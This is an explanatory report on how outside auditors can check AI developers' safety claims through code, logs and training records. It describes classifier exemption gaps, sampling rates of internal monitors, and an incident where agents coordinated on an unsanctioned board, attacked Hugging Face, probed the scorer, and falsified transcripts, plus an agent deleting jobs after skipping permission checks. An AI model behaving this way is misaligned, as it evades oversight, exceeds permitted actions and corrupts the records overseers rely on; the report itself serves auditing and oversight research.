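For each entry point, the auditor follows the code path to the model and looks for any condition that makes a request skip the classifier. The condition might be an account setting, a label attached to the request or the name of the service that sent it. The auditor then needs to find out who can set it and what else it changes. The auditor also checks whether the code holds a request back or lets it through unscreened when the classifier fails to respond in time.

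Exemptions from the classifiers also need checking against approvals. Anthropic used to exempt whole organisations, but from November 19, 2025, it granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees who needed them. An auditor could list the accounts for which the classifiers are actually off and look for an approval for each. Any account without an approval is a finding, and so is any exemption that still covers a whole organisation.

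Comparing the listed exemptions with actual access would have revealed a gap at Anthropic in February 2026. The listed exemptions covered somewhat more than 10,000 people, excluding government users. About 50,000 more people could use the models through the feedback platforms with the classifiers off. The flag that turned off the classifiers was meant for internal traffic, but these people worked for vendors. An auditor reading the code might reasonably have approved a rule that skips the classifier for internal traffic. To find the problem, the auditor would have had to ask which services set the flag and who used those services.

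The people on those platforms had not gone through the vetting that Anthropic described for exempt users. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate fixed answers.

The Next Web does not explain how Anthropic discovered the gap. The stolen key came to light in the same month and on the same platforms, so one investigation may have led to the other, but that is a guess. Anthropic's later check for misuse is better documented. The model it used, Claude Sonnet 5, flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

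| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 |
| Deliberate safety testing | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |

Besides the 62 in the last group, staff read 30 randomly chosen safety-testing transcripts. They found a handful of conversations on topics with both harmless and dangerous uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and it expects building a weapon to take weeks of sustained help. Mowshowitz is less confident about this assumption, because an attacker might be stuck on one problem that a single conversation could solve.

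Anthropic changed its conclusions as well as its systems. In February, it had rated the catastrophic risk from its models in this category "very low but not negligible". In August, it raised that rating to "low" for the same period. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about, and that it was disclosing such failures partly so other developers would look for them.

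### Classifier version and threshold

After confirming that a request reaches a classifier, the auditor needs to identify which one. A classifier typically gives each text a score, and the surrounding code blocks the text if the score is above a threshold. If an engineer raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, a text that scores 0.85 will no longer be blocked, even though the classifier is unchanged. The auditor therefore has to record the threshold as well as the classifier's version.

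Anthropic wrote in February that it had altered its classifiers repeatedly to make them more robust and to reduce costs. Before deploying a significant change, it generally ran a dedicated bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. An auditor could compare the hash of the deployed classifier with that of the version tested in the bounty. If the two differ, the auditor needs to know who decided that the later change was too small to require a new test.

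The answer may vary between servers. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, made by Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and three faults in August and September 2025 affected them differently. InfoQ (2025) summarises the company's account:

- A routing error connected with the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) affected some requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's chips corrupted some output from Opus 4 and 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and from Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2.
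- A hidden bug in a compiler affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Although none of these was a safety classifier failure, the routing error shows how unevenly a single fault can spread. The table gives Anthropic's figures for the share of requests misrouted, along with the random sample size needed for a 95 percent chance of including at least one misrouted request.

| Where and when | Share misrouted | Requests needed |
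|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service, at first | 0.8% | 373 |
| Anthropic's own service, worst hour on August 31 | 16% | 18 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 1,663 |
| Google's Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | More than 748,000 |

An auditor who sampled only Vertex AI would almost certainly have concluded that routing worked. One who tested Anthropic's own service in the worst hour would have found the fault quickly, provided they could recognise a misrouted request, which is easy from routing records but hard from the answers alone. Anthropic itself had trouble with this, because the three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms and users' complaints did not point to one cause.

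In the same account, which Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic stated that it never reduces model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". An auditor could trace this claim too, by searching the routing code for any rule that selects a different model or setting based on load or time of day. Finding one such rule would refute the claim, but confirming it is harder than confirming that something exists, because the auditor has to search all the code that could contain such a rule.

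### Marked requests and matching logs

After reading the code, the auditor can test whether the system handles requests as the code specifies. The auditor and developer agree on a harmless phrase that the classifier will treat as dangerous, and the auditor sends it through every entry point on the list. Engineers test antivirus programs in a similar way, with a harmless file that scanners are set to report. On each route, the system should block the phrase and record this in the log. If the model answers instead, the auditor has found an unscreened path without writing anything dangerous.

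The marked phrase tests whether the classifier is connected, not how well it recognises real danger. The phrase also has to reach the classifier. If an earlier program detects the phrase and returns a standard refusal, the test will pass even when the classifier is off.

The auditor then matches the test requests with the logs and does the same for ordinary traffic. It is best to compare counts from two systems that keep records independently, such as the servers that run the model and the classifier. A day's records might look like this invented example:

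| Entry point | Requests the model answered or blocked | Classifier decisions | Approved exemptions | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | 6,000,000 | 6,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Business API | 3,990,000 | 3,985,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Contractor platform | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

The unexplained requests make up 0.1 percent of the total. A sample of 1,000 requests would miss a share that small more than a third of the time. Here the auditor finds them by subtraction, without reading any conversations.

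The method works only if the classifier records every decision, not just positive results. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, both the classifiers and logging were off.

Even so, the lack of alerts might have been a clue. Safety testers spent months on the feedback platforms deliberately trying to get dangerous answers, which ought to have produced at least a few alerts. Sonnet 5 later flagged 378 of their transcripts. Sonnet 5 is not the classifier that should have been running, so nobody can say how many that classifier would have caught, but it would presumably have caught some.

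Configuration drift can make a trace out of date, but marked requests are easy to send, so a developer could send them automatically on every route after each change and alert someone when an expected block does not appear. Anthropic had a similar problem with filters meant to keep certain documents out of its training data. Mowshowitz quotes the company's admission that the filters were misconfigured and had not removed the documents "for several model generations without anyone noticing". Passing a marked document through the filters before each training run would probably have exposed the fault.

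### Monitors that check only some traffic

Classifiers that block dangerous answers have to run on every request, but developers also use slower monitors that check for problems afterwards. Checking everything is expensive, so these monitors often cover only a sample. A developer can therefore truthfully say "We monitor internal use" even if the monitors check only a small part of the traffic.

Anthropic's August risk report is unusually specific about this. Its monitors look for signs that a model used inside the company is deceiving people, sabotaging work or weakening security. One monitor reads only what the model wrote, and another reads the prompts as well. A security blog's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists their coverage:

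| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Answers | All |
| Other answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Answers | 5% |
| Potentially consequential tool use by the most common coding agents | Prompts and answers | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and answers | 0.2% |
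| All other traffic | Prompts and answers | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The categories overlap, and the second monitor also reads anything the first one flags. But if the 0.2 percent sample is the only check on some kind of activity, a single harmful action has a 1 in 500 chance of being in it. The monitor would be more likely than not to read one such action only if there were about 350 of them. An auditor tracing the monitoring claim would want to compare these percentages with the settings and find out how much traffic falls into each category.

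Some traffic was outside the system altogether. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this without a monitoring record.

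Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have blocked the agents, although its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive computers. A list of entry points should therefore include staff accounts and the programs that agents can start, as well as products. In October 2026, METR reported that reviewers with access to code and configuration had also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring coverage.

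### Changes to prompts and product code

The same approach works for instructions and settings unrelated to classifiers. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. VentureBeat quotes xAI's explanation that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies.

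xAI already had a process for reviewing prompt changes, but whoever made this one got round it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for problems around the clock. It had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

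An auditor who read xAI's policy would have learned that staff were supposed to review prompt changes. The auditor would need to examine the permissions on the live prompt to find out whether this review was enforced. If an employee can edit the prompt directly, the review is optional in practice. A stronger safeguard is a server that rejects any prompt whose hash does not match an approved version. The auditor could test this by asking an engineer to try loading an unapproved but harmless prompt.

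A history of the live prompt would help explain particular answers as well. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the May 14 change was responsible. An auditor with a record of when each prompt was active could at least establish whether that answer came before or after the change.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI traced the problem to an update to the code around the bot and said the underlying language model was not the cause. Checking the approved prompt would not have been enough to find this, because other code can add text to the input before it reaches the model. An auditor therefore has to inspect the complete input that the model receives.

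Anthropic had a less serious problem in spring 2026, when users complained for six weeks about the quality of Claude Code, its programming assistant. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) attributes the problem to three unrelated product changes made in March and April, one of which involved the model's reasoning effort. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. None affected the weights or the API, so testing the model through the API during those weeks would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic had fixed all three by April 20, in version 2.1.116.

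### What outsiders can check without permission

Outsiders can do a small part of this work themselves. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and invited the public to comment on every change. Of the major AI companies checked for Techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, xAI and Anthropic were among the few that had made their prompts public at the time. Anyone can save each version, compare it with the last and look for instructions that conflict with the company's stated policies.

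A published prompt is still a claim by the developer about what is running. If xAI's servers loaded the prompt directly from the public page, everyone could see an unauthorized edit. But if staff copy approved versions to the page separately, someone could change the live prompt without changing the public one. An outsider can look for signs of this by asking the chatbot questions whose answers should noticeably reflect the published instructions. An unexpected answer is a reason to ask the company about it, but it does not prove that the live prompt differs from the published one, since models do not always follow their instructions.

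Software that runs on customers' own devices, such as Claude Code or a phone app, offers more to inspect. An outsider can keep a copy of every release and, where the licence and local law allow, examine which servers the program contacts, which model it requests, what instructions it adds and what its default settings are. A change in a default between two versions may explain a change in quality that tests of the model do not. However, companies often compress this code in ways that make it hard to read, and they can switch features on or off from their servers without releasing a new version.

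None of this works for a classifier on the developer's servers. The customer's program sends a request and receives an answer or a refusal, and it would work the same way whether or not anything screened the request. Outsiders can send harmless borderline questions through each product they have access to and compare how often each one refuses. A product that answers questions the others block is worth reporting to the developer. But Anthropic's contractor platforms were not open to the public, so an outsider could have tested every public version of Claude for eleven months without finding the gap.

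## Reconstructing events from logs and training records

An auditor who traces a safeguard learns how the system works on the day of the inspection. But many of a developer's claims are about the past, such as the claim that a classifier ran throughout June or that no agent tried to sabotage its work. To test these, the auditor needs records made at the time.

### Records and the claims they can test

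Besides the finished weights, a developer may keep checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), the training tasks, the model's answers and their scores. When a model works as an agent, a transcript records its actions and their results, and often its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting.

| Record | A claim it can test | What an auditor would look for |
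|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | The model never showed a tendency to deceive | Deception in an earlier copy that is absent from the final one |
| Training tasks, answers and scores | Training did not reward cheating | High scores for answers that cheated |
| Log of decisions during training | Staff fixed the causes of warning signs | What staff saw before each change, and how they responded |
| Agent transcripts | No agent attempted sabotage inside the company | Actions and reasoning that suggest an attempt |
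| Change log for settings | The classifier was on throughout June | Every change to the setting, with its time and author |
| Compute allocation | A stated share of computing power went to safety research | Which jobs used the processors |

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains why an auditor might need the decision log even with all the training data. Suppose staff notice alarming reasoning in a model's chain of thought and add training examples with nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but if they do it many times, it becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its reasoning. The log would show how often staff did this, although researchers do not yet know how much is acceptable.

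### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, the model hub. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack as it happened, so investigators had to reconstruct it afterwards.

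The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data.

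METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to their behaviour?

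The questions covered June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. The agreement excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report.

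The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request data, and they interviewed nine researchers in some depth. Their main sources were more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 agent transcripts with the original chains of thought.

The transcripts changed the explanation of the attack. A month earlier, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had summarised OpenAI's account as agents breaking in to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR found that the agents seemed to be looking more for clues about how the automated scorer worked than for solutions. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. They may often have been right, since the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. The agents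 also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined in anyway.

A transcript is better evidence of what an agent believed than of whether the belief was true. The agents expected the scorer to examine how they had reached their answers, and they put great effort into dealing with this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check. An auditor would have to look at the scorer's configuration to find out whether it existed.

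About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The investigators could not query HPIM because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it, and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

They therefore could not test how the model would have behaved in other circumstances. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* suggests, for example, telling the model that researchers will be watching closely, which is impossible with only a transcript. If the model then misbehaved less, that would be evidence that it knew the researchers would object.

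OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers a longer period. OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not see the report before publication and did not check its claims.

### Gaps in the record

On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These were reasonable evidence of how the attack worked but poor evidence of what share of the agents on the board had joined in, because the search would tend to leave out agents that had not.

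For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple text search for agents that had used the board. The investigators substantially revised their report over the return visits. They learned only on the last one, for instance, that a term they had taken for a stage in a joint project was an agent's name.

To measure how much was still missing, they chose 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent did, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset, and some appeared to stop early. Allowing for these gaps, METR estimated that it had a bit over 90 percent of the activity.

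The investigators could make this check because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. With the transcripts alone, they could not have counted the messages whose senders were missing. The result applies only to one board in one week. Agents also communicated elsewhere, though METR's scans suggested that these other places carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

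The transcripts did not record the time of each action, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on July 12, and METR does not know why.

Agents had also deliberately falsified some entries in at least 96 of the surviving transcripts, or about 7 percent. The falsifications that investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

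OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. By July 19, according to the company, agents had gained administrator permissions on the computers that ran it and could probably have edited or deleted older messages. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the messages OpenAI copied. It had seen some failed attempts and no successful ones, but it had no transcripts from those last days.

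### Hash-chained logs

A developer can make later changes to a log detectable by linking the entries in a hash chain. Each time the system adds an entry, it calculates:

h_i = H(h_{i-1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the new entry, h_{i-1} is the hash stored with the previous entry, ‖ means joining the two, and H is a cryptographic hash function. Since each hash depends on the one before, h_i is a fingerprint of the entire log through entry i.

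A hash chain that only the developer holds is little protection against tampering by the developer, or by an agent that has taken over its servers. If someone alters entry 400 in a log of 1,000 entries, the stored hash for that entry no longer matches. But whoever controls the log can recalculate the hashes from 400 to 1,000 in well under a second, making the log consistent again.

The chain becomes useful when someone else holds an earlier hash. If a trusted outside party received hash 500 when the system first calculated it, an auditor can recompute hash 500 from the altered log and see that the two differ. A copy of hash 300 would not help, because nothing up to that entry has changed. If the developer deposits the latest hash every hour, anyone who wants to rewrite the log without being caught has at most an hour to do it. The hashes reveal practically nothing about the entries, so the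 developer can deposit them without giving away secrets.

The investigators could have settled the doubt about the message board if OpenAI had kept a hash-chained log of the board's messages and deposited a hash on July 13. They could then have checked whether anyone changed the earlier messages after that date.

But a hash chain also preserves entries that were false when they were written. If OpenAI had chained the agents' transcripts, the falsified entries would have passed every check. An auditor also can't use a chain to find an event that the system never recorded. With logging off, Anthropic's contractor platforms could have had a valid chain that contained none of the contractors' conversations. To find missing events, an auditor has to compare the log with an independent record, as the investigators did with the messages and transcripts.

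### How far to trust AI readers

METR describes most of the transcripts as very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged 5 million tokens, the full set would contain about 5 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 160 working years to read it.

The investigators used AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, with roughly $400,000 of computing credit that OpenAI provided free. METR wrote that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. It was less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

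The AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check thoroughly in six days. One left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thought a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors it found, and it expected that it had missed others.

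GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, it summarised a malicious act without making clear that the act was plainly deceptive. The investigators asked another AI reader to review the same behaviour, and it suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol might have overstated the concern.

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of reader because copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR did not notice the model lying about the transcripts, but was not confident that it would have noticed any lies. Developers face the same difficulty in their everyday monitoring. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) point out in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that these companies now oversee their internal agents mainly with AI monitors, which they often build from their own internal models. They want outside evaluators to test whether these monitors can be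 trusted, how much they cover, and whether they would detect a rogue agent.

Some of METR's findings depend much less on the AI readers' judgment than others. The figure of about 1,200 agents on the board is close to the number of transcripts that a plain text search returned, and anyone with the data can repeat that search. Quotations are also easy to check once an AI reader has found them, although the investigators often needed a lot of context to understand them.

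Estimates of the agents' attitudes are less reliable. METR reports that at least 20 percent of the agents expressed clear interest in falsifying their transcripts, but earlier estimates using looser criteria were around 50 percent.

An AI reader's failure to find something is weak evidence that it isn't there. The search that identified the 96 falsified transcripts missed several cases that the investigators knew about, so the true number is probably higher. An auditor should be similarly cautious when a developer says that an AI review of its logs found no misuse.

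Auditors can estimate how much AI readers miss by giving the same records to two of them, preferably models from different developers. Suppose the first finds 90 falsified transcripts, the second finds 80, and people confirm them all. If the second reader's 80 include 72 of the first reader's 90, it found 80 percent of them. If it also found 80 percent of all the falsified transcripts, the total is about 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. The two readers found 98 between them, so they probably missed about two.

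The calculation assumes that the readers make mistakes independently. If both overlook the same subtle cases, the estimate will be too low. Auditors can also measure what a reader misses by planting passages with known problems, as long as the planted problems are as hard to spot as real ones.

### Looking for problems before an incident

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also gives broader reasons to doubt tests of the final model. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally before release. Many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also behave differently if it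 recognises a test.

Apollo's argument is hard to dispute for HPIM. OpenAI told METR that HPIM was a research model not intended for production, so a pre-release test of the final version would never have included it. Earlier signs had also appeared in training, where agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May, according to OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference.

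The argument is less decisive for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release. Testers might have found that it would join such an attack by running many copies on shared infrastructure, but they would have had to think of that setup beforehand.

Apollo wants outsiders to examine training as it happens, starting with checkpoints. It is especially worried about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. By the end of training, a model might be careful enough never to misbehave visibly, and its reasoning might be too obscure for people to tell what it would do in other situations. Testing an earlier checkpoint could reveal the tendency before the model reached that point. Apollo considers it likely that scheming is easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain. It also has an interest in the answer, because it intends to carry out such assessments.

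In the simplest version, which requires little access, the evaluator sends the developer a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on its checkpoints and returns the results. An evaluator who can query the checkpoints directly can also investigate odd results. Neither method shows whether the model misbehaved on the tasks it was trained on, or whether training rewarded it for doing so. To find that out, the evaluator has to see the training data, which developers guard much more closely. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

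Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine training, evaluations and internal use for signs that models try to subvert the company's controls. The pilot could therefore cover how such behaviour arises, which the Hugging Face investigation left out.

Access to records helps only if someone reads them. OpenAI had its agents' transcripts and still did not notice the attack while it was under way. Outside evaluators could routinely survey the transcripts of agents that developers use internally. AI readers can be fast enough for this if the developer gives them a high enough token limit. METR reports that OpenAI raised the investigators' limit on GPT-5.6 Sol to 400 million tokens a minute for their last visit. At that rate, AI readers could get through the Hugging Face transcripts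 once in about 16 minutes, again assuming an average of 5 million tokens each.

A survey can start without a suspected incident or a written claim. This matters because companies do not generally make structured claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or falsify, as Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Artifact tracing is of little use when a developer has claimed nothing specific, but a survey could still show how often agents exceed their instructions and whether the rate is rising.

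Serious misbehaviour may be so rare that most of the AI reader's alarms are false. Suppose 1 transcript in 100,000 contains an attempt at sabotage, and the AI reader finds every one but also wrongly flags 1 harmless transcript in 1,000. It will raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. People would have to check all of these, or use a second AI reader to narrow them down and then again find out what that reader had missed.

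## How much access each kind of check requires

Anyone with an ordinary account can measure how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. Checking whether every request passes through a safety classifier requires access to the developer's code, settings and logs. Developers are reluctant to give more access than they have to, so auditors benefit from knowing how much each check requires.

### Kinds of access

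*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability of each token or some activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a text). White-box access covers everything, including the weights, and lets the auditor train the model further. With "de facto" white-box access, the auditor can run any analysis through an interface but can't copy the weights.

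Deeper access allows stronger conclusions about a model. With black-box tests, an auditor can find failures but can't rule out others on prompts that nobody tried. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. A black-box auditor can only check whether its answers differ between self-described conservatives and liberals. With access to activations, the auditor can also train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internals. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the information it would need to pander. This isn't conclusive, because the information might be there in a form the classifier can't read.

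Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, including source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results. Most artifact tracing depends on it. An auditor with a complete copy of the weights might still not know which requests skip a classifier, because the routing rules are stored elsewhere. The category is broad enough to include both a model card and the live routing code, so an auditor who reports having had "outside-the-box access" should specify what it included.

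*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) covers time as well as access to the model and information about it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is seldom enough to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

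Charnock and colleagues also propose three levels of access, matched to the standards in the EU code. They designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, and none includes request logs or the rules that send requests to a classifier. The inventory by Brundage and colleagues is closer to what a tracing auditor needs. It lists system logs, routing policies, monitoring dashboards and walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows a process from start to finish.

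As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. OpenAI and Anthropic had been more open about some of their safeguards, giving government evaluators in Britain and the United States access to several versions of their safety classifiers, along with classifier scores, design details and known vulnerabilities.

### Matching questions to artifacts

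The table lists common audit questions, the artifact an auditor would examine to answer each, and the least access required, assuming the developer hands over genuine records.

| Audit question | Artifact needed | Least access required |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the public product refuse a type of request? | Its answers to test prompts | Black-box, through an ordinary account |
| Is the served model the one that evaluators tested? | Answers from both, to the same prompts | Black-box; token probabilities help to detect small differences |
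| What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | A version trained without refusals, with classifiers off | Black-box, but to a version the public can't use |
| How well does a classifier recognise dangerous content? | Its scores on test texts | Grey-box |
| Does the model have harmful abilities that prompting fails to bring out? | The model, with the ability to train it further | Grey-box |
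| Does the classifier screen every request? | Routing rules, exemptions and request counts | Outside-the-box: code, settings and logs |
| Was the classifier on throughout June? | Dated record of changes to its settings | Outside-the-box: logs |
| Does the running program match the reviewed code? | Source code, build record and hash of the running program | Outside-the-box: code and build system |
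| Did training reward cheating? | Training tasks, answers and scores | Outside-the-box: training records |
| Why did a manager exempt an account? | Approval record and the manager's explanation | Outside-the-box: documents and interviews |

The amount of a model that an auditor can see is a poor measure of how sensitive the access is. Sending prompts to a model without safeguards counts as black-box access, but a malicious auditor could use that model to plan an attack. Counting the requests at each entry point requires access to internal systems, but the counts contain no weights, training methods or conversations.

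While lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs (quoted by Casper and colleagues). That argument is reasonable for the questions at the top of the table, since reading code is a poor way to find out how often a model refuses. It doesn't work for questions about routing, as the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms showed.

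### The four AI Assurance Levels

At the higher of Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels, auditors see more, stay longer and take less on trust.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with classifiers on or off; limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
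| 2: moderate | Several months | Grey-box access; samples of logs; computing records; interviews across the company | Sloppy safety work; selective reporting of results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
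| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for artifact inspection, because level 1 auditors largely take the company's statements at face value, while level 2 auditors base their conclusions mainly on what they have checked themselves. Level 2 auditors use the company's documents to plan their work. They then repeat a sample of the company's internal evaluations, compare release checklists and decision records with the stated policy, and confirm that the models they tested are the ones the company serves.

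What an auditor can conclude depends on the level of access. A level 1 auditor might report that it tested a system for three weeks and found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor might report that it reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure.

Even level 2 auditors could have missed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms. They examine a sample of systems and assume it is representative, so they would have found the gap only if the sample included those platforms or the flag that switched off the classifiers. Level 3 auditors can examine any system they choose, so they have a better chance of listing every entry point.

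Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 would become achievable by the middle of the year. They expected level 3 in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 at the soonest, and only if companies and funders invested heavily.

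Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and spending on AI readers could push costs higher. The computing credit for the Hugging Face investigation alone, roughly $400,000, would use up most of a level 1 budget. Automation should make some audit work cheaper, but they note that auditors may respond by using more computing power.

Actual investigations don't always fit one level. METR's eleven-week study of the pace of research at Anthropic used internal data and interviews, as a level 2 audit would. But METR could not query the unreleased models, whereas even a level 1 auditor can normally query the model under review.

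### Testing how much access helps

Most arguments about access rest on reasoning about what an auditor could do with it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured its value in three simulated audits. A small neural network, called a probe, played the auditor. The researchers varied three things:

- **Access:** the probe saw only the model's output, or also its raw scores or token probabilities, or also its hidden layers (successive stages of the model's calculation), starting with the one nearest the output.
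- **Data:** the number of queries or conversations the probe could use.
- **Compute:** the size of the probe, in parameters.

They trained probes for every combination, 64 times each with different random starting points, and tested them on examples held out from training.

| Task | Models audited | Data | Probe size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
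| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
| Detect lies | Four language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[f(x) | a = 1] − E[f(x) | a = 0]|

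Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a person with characteristics x, a is the person's group, and E is the average. If a model gives one group an average score of 0.70 and the other 0.55, the gap is 0.15.

Data and compute mattered most for this task. With moderately large probes, using more queries cut the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10. Using larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is defined entirely by the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough of them learns little more by inspecting the internals.

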